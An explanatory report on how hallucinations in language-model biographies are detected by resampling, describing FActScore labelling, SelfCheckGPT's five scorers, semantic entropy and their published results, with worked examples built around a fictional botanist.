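# Detecting hallucinations in AI-written biographies by comparing repeated samples

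## Why disagreement between samples can reveal an invented fact

A large language model is a program that continues text one small piece at a time, using patterns learned from a very large body of writing. The biographies these models write tend to mix true and false statements in the same tone. Researchers call the false ones hallucinations. For *FActScore* (Min, Krishna and colleagues, 2023), people checked biographies from three commercial systems against Wikipedia. It supported 42.5% of the claims from InstructGPT, 58.3% of those from ChatGPT, and 71.5% of those from PerplexityAI, which could search the web. Those systems are old now, but *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) still found hallucinations in the newest models.

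Some detectors look for hallucinations without consulting any outside source. They take the request that produced the biography, called the main response, and send it to the same model several more times. Each new answer is called a sample. The detector then measures how far the samples agree with each claim in the main response. A claim is one checkable statement, such as a birthplace or an employer. The detector treats wide agreement as evidence for the claim and disagreement as evidence against it.

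### Why asking again can give a different life

A model does not look a person up. It works in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, often three or four characters long. At each step it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, the software draws one at random according to those probabilities, and the process repeats with the new token added to the text. The probability of a whole passage is therefore a product:

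P(text | prompt) = P(token 1 | prompt) × P(token 2 | prompt, token 1) × P(token 3 | prompt, tokens 1–2) × …

A setting called temperature makes the draws more or less varied. At zero the model takes its most likely token every time.

The shape of the probability distribution matters at the few points in a biography where a fact gets decided. *SelfCheckGPT* (Manakul, Liusie and Gales, 2023), which introduced the best-known detector of this kind, contrasts two openings. After "Lionel Messi is a", a model whose training data mentions Messi often will probably put most of its probability on "footballer" and very little on "carpenter". After "John Smith is a", the probability may be spread thinly over many professions. The software still draws a word, and the sentence reads just as smoothly. A second draw may well produce a different profession, and because every later token depends on the earlier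 ones, the rest of the biography can change to match.

Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3, an open model, for Kalai's birthday, telling it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it answered 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, but the true date is in autumn.

Their paper also explains why a model would invent such a date. Birthdays follow no pattern, so a model can't work out a person's birthday from other facts in its training text. From this they derive a lower bound on hallucination after the first stage of training. The expected error rate on such facts should be at least roughly the share of them that appeared exactly once in the training text. If 20% of birthdays appeared once, the model should get at least roughly 20% of birthdays wrong. Later training could in principle teach the model to write "I don't know", but most benchmarks score that answer and a wrong one both as zero,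 so guessing can raise a model's score but never lower it. The bound applies only to how often a model errs, so experiments are needed to show that the errors differ from one sample to the next.

Models can repeat well-learned facts very consistently by comparison. For Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025), Horace He collected 1,000 answers to "Tell me about Richard Feynman" from one model at temperature zero. The answers should in theory have been identical, but server load changes the order in which the hardware adds and rounds numbers, and He obtained 80 different versions. Every one gave Feynman's date of birth as 11 May 1918. The answers first diverged at his birthplace, which 992 gave as "Queens, New York" and 8 as "New York City". Both are correct because Queens is part of the city, but a detector that compared only wording would report a disagreement.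 The consistent date is weaker evidence of knowledge than it might seem, because at temperature zero the model would usually repeat even a weakly preferred date. Detectors therefore draw their samples at higher temperatures.

Resampling estimates the probability that the model will make a particular claim. If the model has a 30% chance of giving a certain birthplace, about three samples in ten will contain it. One older method compares each claim with an encyclopedia or database, which gives more conclusive results, but only for claims the source covers. Another uses the probabilities the model assigned to the tokens in a single answer. This avoids resampling, but some commercial services don't provide access to token probabilities, and these probabilities reflect uncertainty about phrasing as well as uncertainty about the fact.

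### The assumption, and four cases

All these detectors assume that facts the model has learned recur across samples and facts it has invented vary. Manakul and colleagues write that samples are "likely" to agree on known matters and likely to diverge on hallucinated ones. Later work sometimes omits this hedge. *HalluScan* (2026), a comparison of six detection methods, gives as its key intuition that grounded answers will be highly consistent and hallucinated content will vary.

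The assumption has two parts, and either can be false. Suppose that Marta Lindholm, a fictional botanist, was Swedish, was born in Kalmar, took her doctorate at Lund and died in 1981. A model writes a biography of her as its main response, then generates ten samples. The samples might compare with four of the claims in the main response as follows.

| Case | Claim in the main response | Samples that repeat it | Detector's result |
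|---|---|---|---|
| True and stable | She was a Swedish botanist | 10 of 10 | Passes it, correctly |
| False and varying | She died in 1974 | 1 of 10 | Flags it, correctly |
| True but varying | She was born in Kalmar | 3 of 10 | Flags it, wrongly |
| False and stable | She took her doctorate at Uppsala | 10 of 10 | Passes it, wrongly |

The detector gets the first two right. The nationality recurs across samples because the model has learned it. The model hasn't learned the year of death, so the samples give different years in the 1960s, 70s and 80s.

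The birthplace is a false alarm. The model's probability is spread over several towns in the south of Sweden, and the main response happened to name the right one while most of the other samples did not. *LLMs Know More Than They Show* (2024) reports similar mixtures in an experiment that put trivia questions to models 30 times each at temperature 1. Some questions drew the correct answer most of the time, with occasional errors. Others drew a correct and an incorrect answer at similar rates, or more than ten different answers with the correct one among them. The four cases in the table are therefore extremes, and a real claim may fall anywhere between them.

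The doctorate is the more serious failure because the detector gives a falsehood the best possible score. Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) call this a self-consistent error in *Too Consistent to Detect*. They found that a detector based on agreement between samples did about as well as guessing on these errors, and sometimes worse. Drawing more samples would not help with Lindholm's doctorate, because an eleventh sample would most likely name Uppsala too.

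One biography can contain all four cases. *DECK* (2026), which classifies hallucinations by consistency and confidence, describes a biography that repeats a common misconception alongside confabulated dates. This is still a conjecture, because the paper's experiments use short questions with one fact per answer. The paper leaves testing on separate claims to later work.

The table shows that the detector measures stability, which indicates truth only if the assumption holds. *Rethinking Hallucinations* (2026) offers some direct evidence of this from three related scores, based on perplexity, entropy and surprisal. The scores separated answers that were stable across different prompts from answers that were not, but were much worse at separating correct answers from incorrect ones. The experiment varied the prompt, not the random draw, so it applies to resampling only by analogy, though the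 analogy is close.

### Hallucination and confabulation

Lindholm's year of death and her doctorate are both hallucinations, meaning false claims that the model states as fact. Only the year of death is a confabulation. *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* (Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues, 2024) uses that word only for claims that are both wrong and arbitrary. A claim is arbitrary if the answer depends on irrelevant details such as the random seed, the number that determines the model's random draws. In the paper's example, a model asked about the target of the cancer drug sotorasib sometimes answers KRAS G12C, which is correct, and sometimes KRAS G12D, which is wrong, even though the instructions are identical. A blog post with the same title from the same Oxford group, OATML, describes a test based on this definition, which is to ask again with a different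 seed and see whether the answer changes.

Farquhar and colleagues set aside errors that have other causes. A model may be consistently wrong because its training text contained a misconception, it reasons badly in a systematic way, or training rewarded a false answer. They argue that grouping all of these under one heading is unhelpful, and they don't claim that their detector will find them. This division seems right because it matches what resampling can and cannot detect. But resampling tests only half of the definition. It can show that an answer is arbitrary but not that it is wrong, since the correct birthplace in Kalmar was also arbitrary.

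Other writers use the word more loosely. According to *Latest NIST Guidance Identifies Generative AI Risks and Corresponding Mitigation Strategies* (2024), a summary by the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine, the US standards agency NIST applies "confabulation" in its *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework* (2024) to erroneous content that a system presents confidently, with no requirement that it vary between samples. Lindholm's doctorate would also count under that definition. From here on, this report uses "confabulation" in the narrower sense.

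### How a claim gets its label

To test a detector, researchers need claims already marked true or false. Farquhar and colleagues marked a small set by hand. They had GPT-4 write biographies of 21 people who have Wikipedia pages but little other coverage, split the biographies into 150 claims, and judged 45 of them false. Manakul and colleagues had annotators mark whole sentences, which is quicker but coarser, because one sentence can contain both supported and unsupported information. Min and colleagues found that 40% of ChatGPT's sentences mixed the two.

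FActScore, the procedure of Min and colleagues, has become a common template. It runs as follows:

1. Choose people who have Wikipedia pages (183 in the original study) and prompt the model with "Tell me a bio of" and the name. Discard refusals.
2. Break each biography into atomic facts, short sentences that each carry one piece of information. InstructGPT produced a first version and human annotators corrected it.
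3. Have other annotators label each atomic fact. Irrelevant means that it has no clear bearing on the request. Every other fact gets Supported or Not-supported after a search of the English Wikipedia.

The FActScore of a biography is the fraction of its facts that are supported. Two annotators independently labeled a tenth of the data and agreed on 88% to 96% of labels, depending on which system wrote the text.

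Min and colleagues argue that factual precision should be measured against a source that readers trust, so they deliberately use "supported" as a weaker term than "true". A correct detail that Wikipedia omits can be labeled Not-supported, and researchers who treat that label as "false" will count some correct details as errors.

Human labelling cost about $4 per biography, so Min and colleagues built an automatic version. It retrieves Wikipedia passages about the person and gives them to a language model, which judges whether each atomic fact is true or false. For each of the three systems, the best variant came within two percentage points of the human score. These scores are averages, so wrong labels in opposite directions cancel out. Testing a detector depends on the individual labels, and Min and colleagues concede that the automatic version is imperfect at those. Later studies rely on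 it anyway. *Multi-group Uncertainty Quantification for Long-form Text Generation* (2024), for example, uses a small open model, Llama 2 7B Chat, to split the biographies and check the pieces against Wikipedia.

### Scoring a detector

A detector gives each claim a suspicion score, and the two usual metrics measure how well those scores match the labels. AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the chance that a randomly chosen false claim gets a higher suspicion score than a randomly chosen true one. Random guessing gives an AUROC of 0.5, and a perfect ranking gives 1.

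The four claims about Lindholm show how to calculate the AUROC. Each claim's score is the share of samples that fail to repeat it, which is 0 for her nationality, 0.9 for the year of death, 0.7 for the birthplace and 0 for the doctorate. The year of death and the doctorate are false and the other two claims are true, so there are four pairs of one false and one true claim. The year of death scores higher than both true claims, which counts as two wins. The doctorate ties with the nationality, which counts as half a win, and scores lower than the birthplace, which counts as none. The AUROC is 2.5 divided by 4, or 0.625.

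Removing the doctorate from the list raises the AUROC to 1, even though the detector hasn't changed. Farquhar and colleagues regard their own scores as a lower bound on how well their method finds confabulations for the same reason. Their test counts every wrong answer as something to catch, including consistent errors that the method was not meant to find. The lower AUROC, which includes the doctorate, is the relevant one for a reader who only wants to know which claims are false.

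The detector flags every claim that scores above a threshold. Precision is the share of flagged claims that are false, and recall is the share of all false claims that it flags. Lowering the threshold step by step traces a curve of precision against recall, and the area under this curve is called AUC-PR.

An AUC-PR score is hard to interpret without knowing what share of the claims were false. If a detector scores claims at random, its precision stays close to the share of false claims in the data at every threshold. Random guessing therefore has an AUC-PR equal to the share of positives, here the false claims, while its AUROC stays at 0.5 (Saito and Rehmsmeier, 2015, *The Precision-Recall Plot Is More Informative than the ROC Plot*). In the data of Manakul and colleagues, 1,392 of 1,908 sentences contained an inaccuracy, so random scoring would get an AUC-PR of 72.96 out of 100. On the 150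 claims of Farquhar and colleagues, it would get 30. An AUC-PR of 75 would be barely better than chance on the first dataset but a strong result on the second.

Researchers disagree about which measure to trust more. Saito and Rehmsmeier prefer precision and recall when one class is much rarer than the other, because precision directly measures the share of flags that are correct. McDermott, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *A Closer Look at AUROC and AUPRC under Class Imbalance*, reply that rarity should not decide the choice. In their analysis, correcting any wrongly ordered pair of neighbours in the ranking raises AUROC by the same amount, whereas AUC-PR rises more for corrections near the top. AUC-PR therefore suits an editor who has time to look up only the five most suspect claims in a biography. AUROC is safer for comparing detectors across collections with different shares of false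 claims.

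## Comparing each sentence with resampled biographies: SelfCheckGPT

Manakul and colleagues designed SelfCheckGPT for models that return text and nothing else, as ChatGPT did when they wrote. The detector scores whole sentences, not separate claims, and works in three steps:

1. Generate the main response at temperature 0.
2. Send the same prompt another 20 times at temperature 1.
3. Compare each sentence of the main response with each sample, and average the 20 results into one score. A score near 0 means that the samples support the sentence, and a score near 1 means that it is probably a hallucination.

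The third step is the difficult one because two biographies can agree on a fact in different words or disagree on it in almost the same words. Manakul and colleagues tried five methods of comparison.

### The five scorers

**BERTScore** measures how similar two texts are by comparing a language model's numerical representations of their words. The scorer finds the sentence in each sample that is most similar to the one being checked, averages these similarities across the samples and subtracts the average from 1. It can miss contradictions between sentences that are otherwise very similar, such as "She died in 1974" and "She died in 1968".

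**Question answering** turns the sentence into multiple-choice questions, such as "When did Lindholm die?" with four possible years. A separate system answers each question from the main response and then from each sample. In the basic version, the score is the share of samples that lead to a different answer. The final version also gives less weight to samples that don't contain the information needed to answer. This raised the correlation with human judgements of whole passages from 57 to 61, where 100 is perfect.

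**The n-gram scorer** builds a small language model from the samples, as a rough substitute for the token probabilities that the provider withholds. The simplest version, called unigram, counts how often each token occurs in the samples and the main response together, and divides by the total number of tokens to get the token's probability p. Each token gets a suspicion value of −log p. A sentence's score is either the average of these values or the value for its rarest token. Unlike the other four scores, this score can exceed 1.

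**The entailment classifier** tests whether one text, if true, makes another true. Manakul and colleagues used DeBERTa-v3-large, a fairly small language model that other researchers had developed, trained on labelled pairs of sentences. It reads a sample followed by the sentence under test and produces a raw score for each of three relations, which are entailment, contradiction and neutral. The detector discards the neutral score and converts the other two into a probability of contradiction:

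P(contradict | sentence i, sample n) = exp(z_c) / (exp(z_e) + exp(z_c))

Here z_c is the raw score for contradiction and z_e the raw score for entailment. The sentence's final score is the average over the N samples:

S_NLI(i) = (1/N) × Σ P(contradict | sentence i, sample n)

NLI stands for natural language inference, the usual name for this kind of classification.

**The prompted model** does the same job with a general-purpose language model. The prompt contains one sample as "context" and one sentence, and asks whether the context supports the sentence, yes or no. The detector converts the reply into a number x(i, n), which is 0 for yes, 1 for no and 0.5 for anything else, and averages again:

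S_Prompt(i) = (1/N) × Σ x(i, n)

GPT-3 replied with a plain yes or no about 98% of the time. Weaker models, including the first LLaMA, could not make the comparison reliably.

### One sentence and five samples

Suppose the main response about Marta Lindholm contains the sentence "Lindholm died in 1974", but she died in 1981. Five samples might compare with that sentence as follows. All the numbers are invented.

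| Sample | What it contains about her death | Entailment classifier | Prompted model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | She died in 1968 | 0.97 | No, 1 |
| 2 | She died in 1974 | 0.02 | Yes, 0 |
| 3 | She died in 1982 | 0.98 | No, 1 |
| 4 | Nothing | 0.60 | No, 1 |
| 5 | She died in the mid-1970s | 0.38 | Neither, 0.5 |
| Average | | 0.59 | 0.70 |

Both scorers rate the sentence as suspect, but they treat the fourth sample differently. The classifier might give it a probability of 0.90 for neutral, 0.06 for contradiction and 0.04 for entailment. The detector discards the neutral class, so the score is 0.06 / (0.06 + 0.04), or 0.60. This score depends only on how the classifier split the remaining 0.10, even though it put 0.90 on the sample neither supporting nor contradicting the sentence. The prompted model replies "no" because the sample doesn't support the sentence, so it treats an omission as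 evidence against the claim. This can count against a true but minor detail that most short biographies leave out.

The unigram scorer would find the rarest token. If the five samples and the main response contain 900 tokens in total and "1974" occurs twice, "1974" would get a suspicion value of −log(2/900), or 6.1 with natural logarithms. A word that occurs 12 times, such as "botanist", would get 4.3. The scorer doesn't use context, so if another sample mentioned that Lindholm published a book in 1974, the false year of death would get a lower suspicion value.

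Now suppose the sentence had been "Lindholm took her doctorate at Uppsala and died in 1974". The prompted model would probably still answer "no" for the first sample, because the sample contradicts half of the sentence. The score would be about the same, and a reader couldn't tell from it which half to check.

### The annotated biographies

No suitable test data existed, so Manakul and colleagues made their own. They started from WikiBio, a collection of the openings of Wikipedia biographies. They drew 238 articles at random from the longest fifth of its test set, which kept out very obscure subjects. They had text-davinci-003, a version of OpenAI's GPT-3 and a leading model at the time, write a Wikipedia-style passage on each subject. The passages contained 1,908 sentences, about eight per passage.

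Annotators gave every sentence one of three labels. They marked 761 sentences (39.9%) as majorly inaccurate, meaning wholly hallucinated and unrelated to the subject. They marked 631 (33.1%) as minorly inaccurate, meaning that they contained something false but related to the subject, and 516 (27.0%) as accurate.

Two people labelled 201 of the sentences, and the harsher label was used when they disagreed. Manakul and colleagues measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 when annotators agree no more often than chance and 1 when they always agree. Kappa was 0.595 for the three labels and 0.748 after merging the two kinds of inaccuracy. The annotators agreed fairly well on whether a sentence contained an error, but less well on how serious it was.

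### What the scorers achieved in 2023

In the table of main results, the first column of numbers is the AUC-PR for finding sentences with any inaccuracy. The second is the AUC-PR for the harder task of finding majorly inaccurate sentences, excluding passages that GPT-3 invented entirely. The third is the Pearson correlation between a passage's average score and its average human label, multiplied by 100.

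| Method | Any inaccuracy | Harder task | Passage correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random scoring | 72.96 | 29.72 | – |
| LLaMA-30B's token probabilities (average) | 75.43 | 30.32 | 21.72 |
| GPT-3's own token probabilities (average) | 83.21 | 38.89 | 57.04 |
| BERTScore | 81.96 | 45.96 | 58.18 |
| Question answering | 84.26 | 40.06 | 61.07 |
| Unigram, rarest token | 85.63 | 41.04 | 64.71 |
| Entailment classifier | 92.50 | 45.17 | 74.14 |
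| Prompted model (ChatGPT) | 93.42 | 53.19 | 78.32 |

The prompted scorer came first on all three measures. People usually quote its score of 93.42, but its score of 53.19 better indicates how useful the detector would be to a reader.

One reason is that random scoring already gets 72.96 on the first task, but only 29.72 on the harder one. The prompted scorer covers about three quarters of the distance from chance to 100 on the first task and only a third on the harder one.

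The wholly invented passages also make the first task easier. All 276 sentences in these 32 passages were majorly inaccurate. When GPT-3 had no information about the subject, each sample could describe a different life. A detector could then flag every sentence without distinguishing between them, and a reader could discard the whole biography. The harder task keeps the other 206 passages, which may mix true and false sentences, so the detector has to pick out the majorly inaccurate ones. An AUC-PR of 53.19 means that about half of the flagged sentences were majorly inaccurate, averaged over all levels of recall.

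In the harder task, only majorly inaccurate sentences count as correct finds, so flagging any of the 631 minorly inaccurate ones counts as a false alarm. Annotators would probably have called "Lindholm died in 1974" minorly inaccurate, because it is about the right person and gets one detail wrong, so flagging it would have lowered the score. The score of 53.19 therefore understates the detector's value to someone who wants to find every error. It also depends on the distinction between major and minor inaccuracy, which annotators found the hardest to draw. Neither task directly measures how well SelfCheckGPT finds a single wrong detail in a mostly accurate biography.

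On whole passages, the prompted scorer's correlation with human scores was 78.32, which is high enough to use it to decide which biographies to check first. The wholly invented passages may also have raised the correlation, since they all sit at one extreme of the human scale.

The prompted scorer's main drawback was cost. Comparing 1,908 sentences with 20 samples each takes 38,160 prompts, which Manakul and colleagues priced at about $200 with GPT-3 and $20 with ChatGPT. They suggested the entailment classifier as the practical choice because it was much cheaper and nearly as accurate. The classifier came within a point of the prompted scorer on the first task, but on the harder task it scored eight points lower and did slightly worse than BERTScore.

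GPT-3 and ChatGPT each judged the same 7,632 comparisons and agreed on 82% of them. ChatGPT's answers matched human judgements of the passages slightly better, even though GPT-3 had written the text.

### Why word counts work and another model's probabilities don't

The unigram scorer ignores grammar and meaning, yet it beat BERTScore and question answering on two of the three measures. It works because invented details in a biography are often single tokens or short strings, such as a year, a surname or a town, that may occur only once or twice in the 20 samples. Words like "born" and "university" occur throughout the samples, so they are little help in detecting errors.

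This also explains why the rarest token is a better guide than the average. An average includes all the sentence's common words, which dilute the effect of the one suspicious token. Switching from the rarest token to the average cut the unigram scorer's passage correlation from 64.71 to 40.68. Counting longer sequences steadily lowered the rarest-token version's AUC-PR for any inaccuracy, from 85.63 with single tokens to 84.12 with sequences of five, probably because phrasing alone can make a long sequence rare.

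An alternative is to score each sentence by the probability GPT-3 itself assigned to the least likely token. This gave an AUC-PR of 87.51 for detecting sentences with any inaccuracy, better than every SelfCheckGPT scorer except the entailment classifier and the prompted model. But many users can't see GPT-3's token probabilities, so Manakul and colleagues tried running the finished text through a different, open model and using the probabilities it assigned to each token.

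This worked badly. LLaMA-30B scored barely above chance, and OPT-30B, another open model, scored below it, with an AUC-PR of 67.70 and a passage correlation of −32. Manakul and colleagues attribute this to differences in how models write. LLaMA may give an ordinary word a low probability because it would have phrased the sentence another way, so the probability reflects differences in style as well as uncertainty about the fact. The negative correlations may also arise because accurate biographies are full of specific names that are hard for a second model to predict, whereas invented ones can consist of bland phrases that any model would easily predict.

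Entropy, which measures how widely a model's probability spreads over possible next tokens, worked better. LLaMA-30B's average entropy scored 80.80 for detecting any inaccuracy and 39.01 on the harder task, where it matched GPT-3's own probabilities. This is probably because entropy doesn't depend on which token GPT-3 chose, so it can be high wherever LLaMA's predictions about a fact are uncertain too. Even so, LLaMA's uncertainty is only a proxy for that of GPT-3, which wrote the biographies, whereas SelfCheckGPT's samples come from GPT-3 itself.

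### Newer judges, same biographies

All these figures are for text written by text-davinci-003, which is now several generations out of date. Much of the later work reused the GPT-3 passages and replaced only the model that compares them with the samples.

*SelfCheck-Eval* (Muhammed, Tuccari et al., 2026) tested three families of scorers on the passages: word counts, entailment classifiers and prompted models. The best scorer for inaccurate sentences was GPT-4o, prompted to reason step by step before answering. Its AUC-PR was 94.14, less than a point above the 2023 result. *FactSelfCheck* (Sawczyn, Binkowski et al., 2025) got 93.60 with Llama 3.1 70B. There may be little left to gain on this measure, since Manakul and colleagues reached only 93.59 when they replaced the samples with the real Wikipedia text.

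Better judges helped more with recognising accurate sentences. On this task, random scoring would get 27.04, ChatGPT scored 67.09 in 2023, and GPT-4o scored 74.95. A stronger model may be better at detecting when a sample supports a sentence in different words. The highest passage correlation, 78.48, came from Llama 3.1 8B and was almost the same as the original 78.32.

Newer models and methods did not always score much higher. Step-by-step reasoning lowered GPT-3.5's score for detecting inaccurate sentences from 93.42 to 90.59. When Muhammed and colleagues trained larger models as entailment classifiers, Mistral 7B scored 92.68, almost the same as the much smaller DeBERTa, but Llama 3.1 8B scored only 76.85, close to chance. Adding word similarity to the unigram scorer raised its score by little more than a point.

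### Other tasks and newer biographies

SelfCheckGPT is still a standard point of comparison. In *OpenHalDet*, Li, Fang and colleagues (2026) ran it and 15 other detectors on 17 datasets, none of them biographies. They found that how well a detector works depends on both the task and the model.

The entailment classifier nearly tied with the prompted scorer on the GPT-3 biographies, but it did much worse than the prompted scorer on FavaMultiSamples, a second collection with human labels that Sawczyn and colleagues built from questions on many subjects. There, the prompted scorer reached an AUC-PR of 46.91 and the classifier reached 32.58, against a chance level of 21.70. *Consistency Is the Key* (2025) reports that on short factual questions answered by Llama 3.1 8B, the prompted scorer reached an AUC-PR of 54 and a newer method reached 66. The newer method has a model regenerate the key facts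 in an answer and compares the two versions.

The detectors had even more trouble with mathematics. Muhammed and colleagues tested them on GPT-4o's solutions to 998 problems from the American Invitational Mathematics Examination, a school competition. They conclude that the detectors catch wrong solutions well but struggle to recognise correct ones. Part of that contrast comes from the data, because 861 of the solutions contained an error. Random scoring would therefore get about 86.3 for wrong solutions and 13.7 for correct ones, so the unigram scorer's 85.69 and 14.91 are no better than guessing. The prompted scorer did better, reaching 95.66 and 56.95 with GPT-3.5 as the judge. With GPT-4o, the best judge of biographies, it scored only 30.58 on correct solutions.

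*Fine-Grained Uncertainty Quantification for Long-Form Language Model Outputs* (Bouchard, Chauhan and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to rerunning the original experiment on newer biographies. The study used 500 biography prompts from the FActScore project and five models from 2024 and 2025: Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini and Llama 4 Maverick. Each model wrote a main response and ten samples, and Gemini 2.5 Flash labelled the sentences by comparing them with Wikipedia. One of the study's scorers uses the same formula as SelfCheckGPT's entailment score, reversed so that a high value means support.

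That scorer had an AUROC of 0.61 to 0.70 for sentences, depending on the model. Its correlation with the accuracy of whole biographies was between 0.33 and 0.52, compared with 0.74 for the entailment classifier on the GPT-3 passages. Keeping the neutral class, so that the score was the probability of entailment, raised the sentence AUROC for all five models, to between 0.65 and 0.72. The weakness that Lindholm's fourth sample illustrates therefore seems to make the detector less accurate in practice.

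The drop since 2023 doesn't prove that newer hallucinations are harder to detect, because the people, the classifier, the number of samples and the labelling method all changed too. The labels were noisy, since GPT-4o's verdict matched Gemini's on only 82% to 85% of the sentences checked. The sentences also averaged about five claims each, and a sample that supports only four of the five doesn't entail the sentence.

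There is also some reason to expect a real decline, because detectors of this kind rely on a model's errors varying between samples. *From Tokens to Semantics* (Pawar, Ramanayake and colleagues, 2026) tested a standard detector, which measures disagreement in meaning between samples, with GPT-5.4 on seven datasets, none of them made up of biographies. Its AUROC was no higher than 0.62 on any of them. Bouchard and colleagues did not include the prompted scorer, the strongest of the original five, so their results don't show how well it would do on biographies from newer models.

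## Grouping answers by meaning: semantic entropy

SelfCheckGPT compares each sentence with whole resampled biographies, but a sample may omit the fact in question, and a sentence that contains several facts gets only one score. Farquhar and colleagues at Oxford instead turn each claim into short questions, have the model answer each question several times, and measure how widely the answers differ in meaning. They call this measure semantic entropy. They first developed it for questions with one short answer, in an earlier paper, *Semantic Uncertainty*, and extended it to biographies in 2024.

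### Why word-level entropy misleads

Entropy can measure spread over whole answers as well as over next tokens. For a question x with possible answers y, the entropy is

PE(x) = −Σ P(y | x) × ln P(y | x)

where the sum runs over all the answers. It is low when one answer has nearly all the probability and high when many answers are about equally likely.

A language model assigns probabilities to strings of tokens, so the simplest way to compute the entropy of its answers is to count every different string as a different answer. Suppose we ask a model where Marta Lindholm took her doctorate, and it gives a third of its probability to each of "Uppsala", "At Uppsala University" and "She took it in Uppsala". The entropy is ln 3, or 1.10. A second model that divides its probability equally between "Uppsala", "Lund" and "Stockholm" has the same entropy, even though its answers disagree about the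 fact and the first model's answers don't.

The same thing happened with LLaMA 2 Chat 70B, an open model from 2023. When it was asked which sector of construction covers refineries, mills and power generation, its answers named the industrial sector in several different wordings. Word-level entropy flagged the answer as a confabulation, but semantic entropy did not.

Length causes a further distortion because an answer's probability is the product of its token probabilities. If every token has a probability of 0.9, a ten-token answer gets 0.35 and a three-token answer gets 0.73. Farquhar and colleagues therefore average the logarithms of the token probabilities instead of adding them, which gives both answers 0.9. They acknowledge that this correction has little theoretical justification, though it has had some success in practice.

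### Sample, cluster, compute

For short questions, Farquhar and colleagues first sampled ten answers at temperature 1. They then sampled one more at temperature 0.1, treated it as the model's actual answer, and marked it right or wrong.

The second step is to cluster the answers by meaning. Two answers go in the same cluster if each entails the other, as "The capital of France is Paris" and "Paris is the capital of France" do. The classifier or language model that checks entailment also takes the question as input, because the answer "Paris" entails nothing without it.

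The first answer starts a cluster. The program compares each later answer with the first member of each existing cluster and adds it to that cluster if the two answers entail each other. An answer that matches no existing cluster starts a new one. One comparison per cluster should be enough, because if A means the same as B, and B means the same as C, then A means the same as C.

The third step is to compute the entropy over clusters instead of strings:

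P(c | x) = Σ P(s | x), summed over the answers s in cluster c

SE(x) = −Σ P(c | x) × ln P(c | x), summed over the clusters c

In practice the program only has the answers it sampled, so it rescales the cluster probabilities to add up to 1 before applying the second formula.

GPT-4 did not reveal its token probabilities when Farquhar and colleagues ran their experiments, so they also devised a discrete version that only counts answers:

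P(c | x) ≈ number of answers in cluster c / total number of answers

They found that it performed about as well as the full version. With four answers about Lindholm's doctorate, it works as follows.

| The four answers | Calculation | Semantic entropy |
|---|---|---|
| Uppsala, Uppsala, Uppsala, Uppsala | −1 × ln 1 | 0 |
| Uppsala, Uppsala, Uppsala, Lund | −(0.75 × ln 0.75) − (0.25 × ln 0.25) | 0.56 |
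| Uppsala, Lund, Stockholm, Gothenburg | −4 × (0.25 × ln 0.25) | 1.39 |

Four answers can also form two pairs, which gives a score of 0.69, or one pair and two single answers, which gives 1.04. The answers in the first row repeat a falsehood, since Lindholm took her doctorate at Lund, but they get the lowest possible score.

Token probabilities can change the result considerably. Suppose the three Uppsala answers in the second row have length-adjusted probabilities of 0.6, 0.5 and 0.4, and the Lund answer has 0.1. The Uppsala cluster adds up to 1.5, but a probability can't exceed 1, so the program has to rescale. Dividing by the total of 1.6 gives 0.94 for Uppsala and 0.06 for Lund, and the entropy falls from 0.56 to 0.23.

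Semantic entropy is a score for the question, not for any particular answer to it. In the second row, the score is 0.56 whether the main response named Uppsala or Lund. SelfCheckGPT would distinguish the two cases, because two of the other three answers would support the main response if it named Uppsala, and none would if it named Lund. Semantic entropy is therefore a natural way to decide whether a model should answer a question at all, but it loses some information when used to check an existing answer.

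### Results on short questions

On short questions, semantic entropy reached an average AUROC of 0.790, compared with 0.691 for word-level entropy. Farquhar and colleagues averaged the scores across 30 combinations of six open models and five datasets, which covered trivia, general knowledge, biology, Google searches and simple arithmetic problems. Two other methods did about as well as word-level entropy. P(True), in which researchers show the model its sampled answers and ask whether the main one is true, reached 0.698. A classifier trained on the model's internal representations reached 0.687, and did worse when the test questions came from a different dataset than the training questions.

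These figures are now mainly of historical interest because they come from 2023 versions of LLaMA 2, Falcon and Mistral. They are also averages over five datasets, and results vary a lot between datasets. When *Embedding Semantic Entropy* (2026) reran the method with Falcon-7B-Instruct, the method's AUROC ranged from 0.665 on SQuAD, the general knowledge set, to 0.831 on the biology questions.

Semantic entropy's advantage over simpler scores has also become less certain. *From Signals to Transfer* (2026), a study of classifiers trained on a model's internal signals, used semantic entropy as a baseline on the open model Qwen-3-8B. On one set of biographies, semantic entropy had an AUROC of 0.72, against 0.67 for an entropy score that ignores meaning. On a second set, semantic entropy had 0.62 and the simpler score 0.69. The standard errors were 0.02 to 0.025, so the reversal is unlikely to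 be noise. Across seven other subjects, such as cities and films, semantic entropy did better on three and worse on four.

### When the clusters are wrong

Semantic entropy depends on judging whether two answers mean the same thing, and Farquhar and colleagues give an example where this judgement failed. They asked LLaMA 2 Chat 70B when the broadcaster BSkyB launched its digital service. Some answers gave 1 October 1998 and others gave only 1998. The full date entails the year but not vice versa, so the method put them in separate clusters and treated a correct, consistent answer as a confabulation. Word-level entropy classified this case correctly because the answers were worded so similarly.

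The clusters can also be too broad. In their blog post, Farquhar and colleagues describe a question about which part of the body encephalitis inflames. The system put "brain" and "central nervous system" in the same cluster, although only "brain" is correct. Such errors lower the entropy and can hide a real disagreement. There is no general rule for how fine the distinctions should be. The difference between "1974" and "12 March 1974" doesn't matter to a reader who wants to know roughly when Lindholm lived, but it does to someone checking a death certificate.

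Several later methods replace the yes-or-no judgement with a degree of similarity. Li and Du (2026), in *Soft-Community Kernel Rényi Spectrum for Semantic Uncertainty Estimation in Large Language Models*, give each pair of answers a weight between 0 and 1. The weight combines an embedding similarity, which compares numerical representations of the two answers, with the strength of entailment in both directions:

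W = (embedding similarity)^0.5 × (entailment A→B × entailment B→A)^0.5

Suppose "1974" and "12 March 1974" have an embedding similarity of 0.9, and the entailment scores are 0.95 from date to year and 0.3 from year to date. The weight is then about 0.5, so the answers count as partly alike. Each answer can belong to several groups to different degrees, and a setting controls how much rare meanings count in the final entropy. Li and Du report more stable estimates than earlier methods gave on short questions, particularly with few samples.

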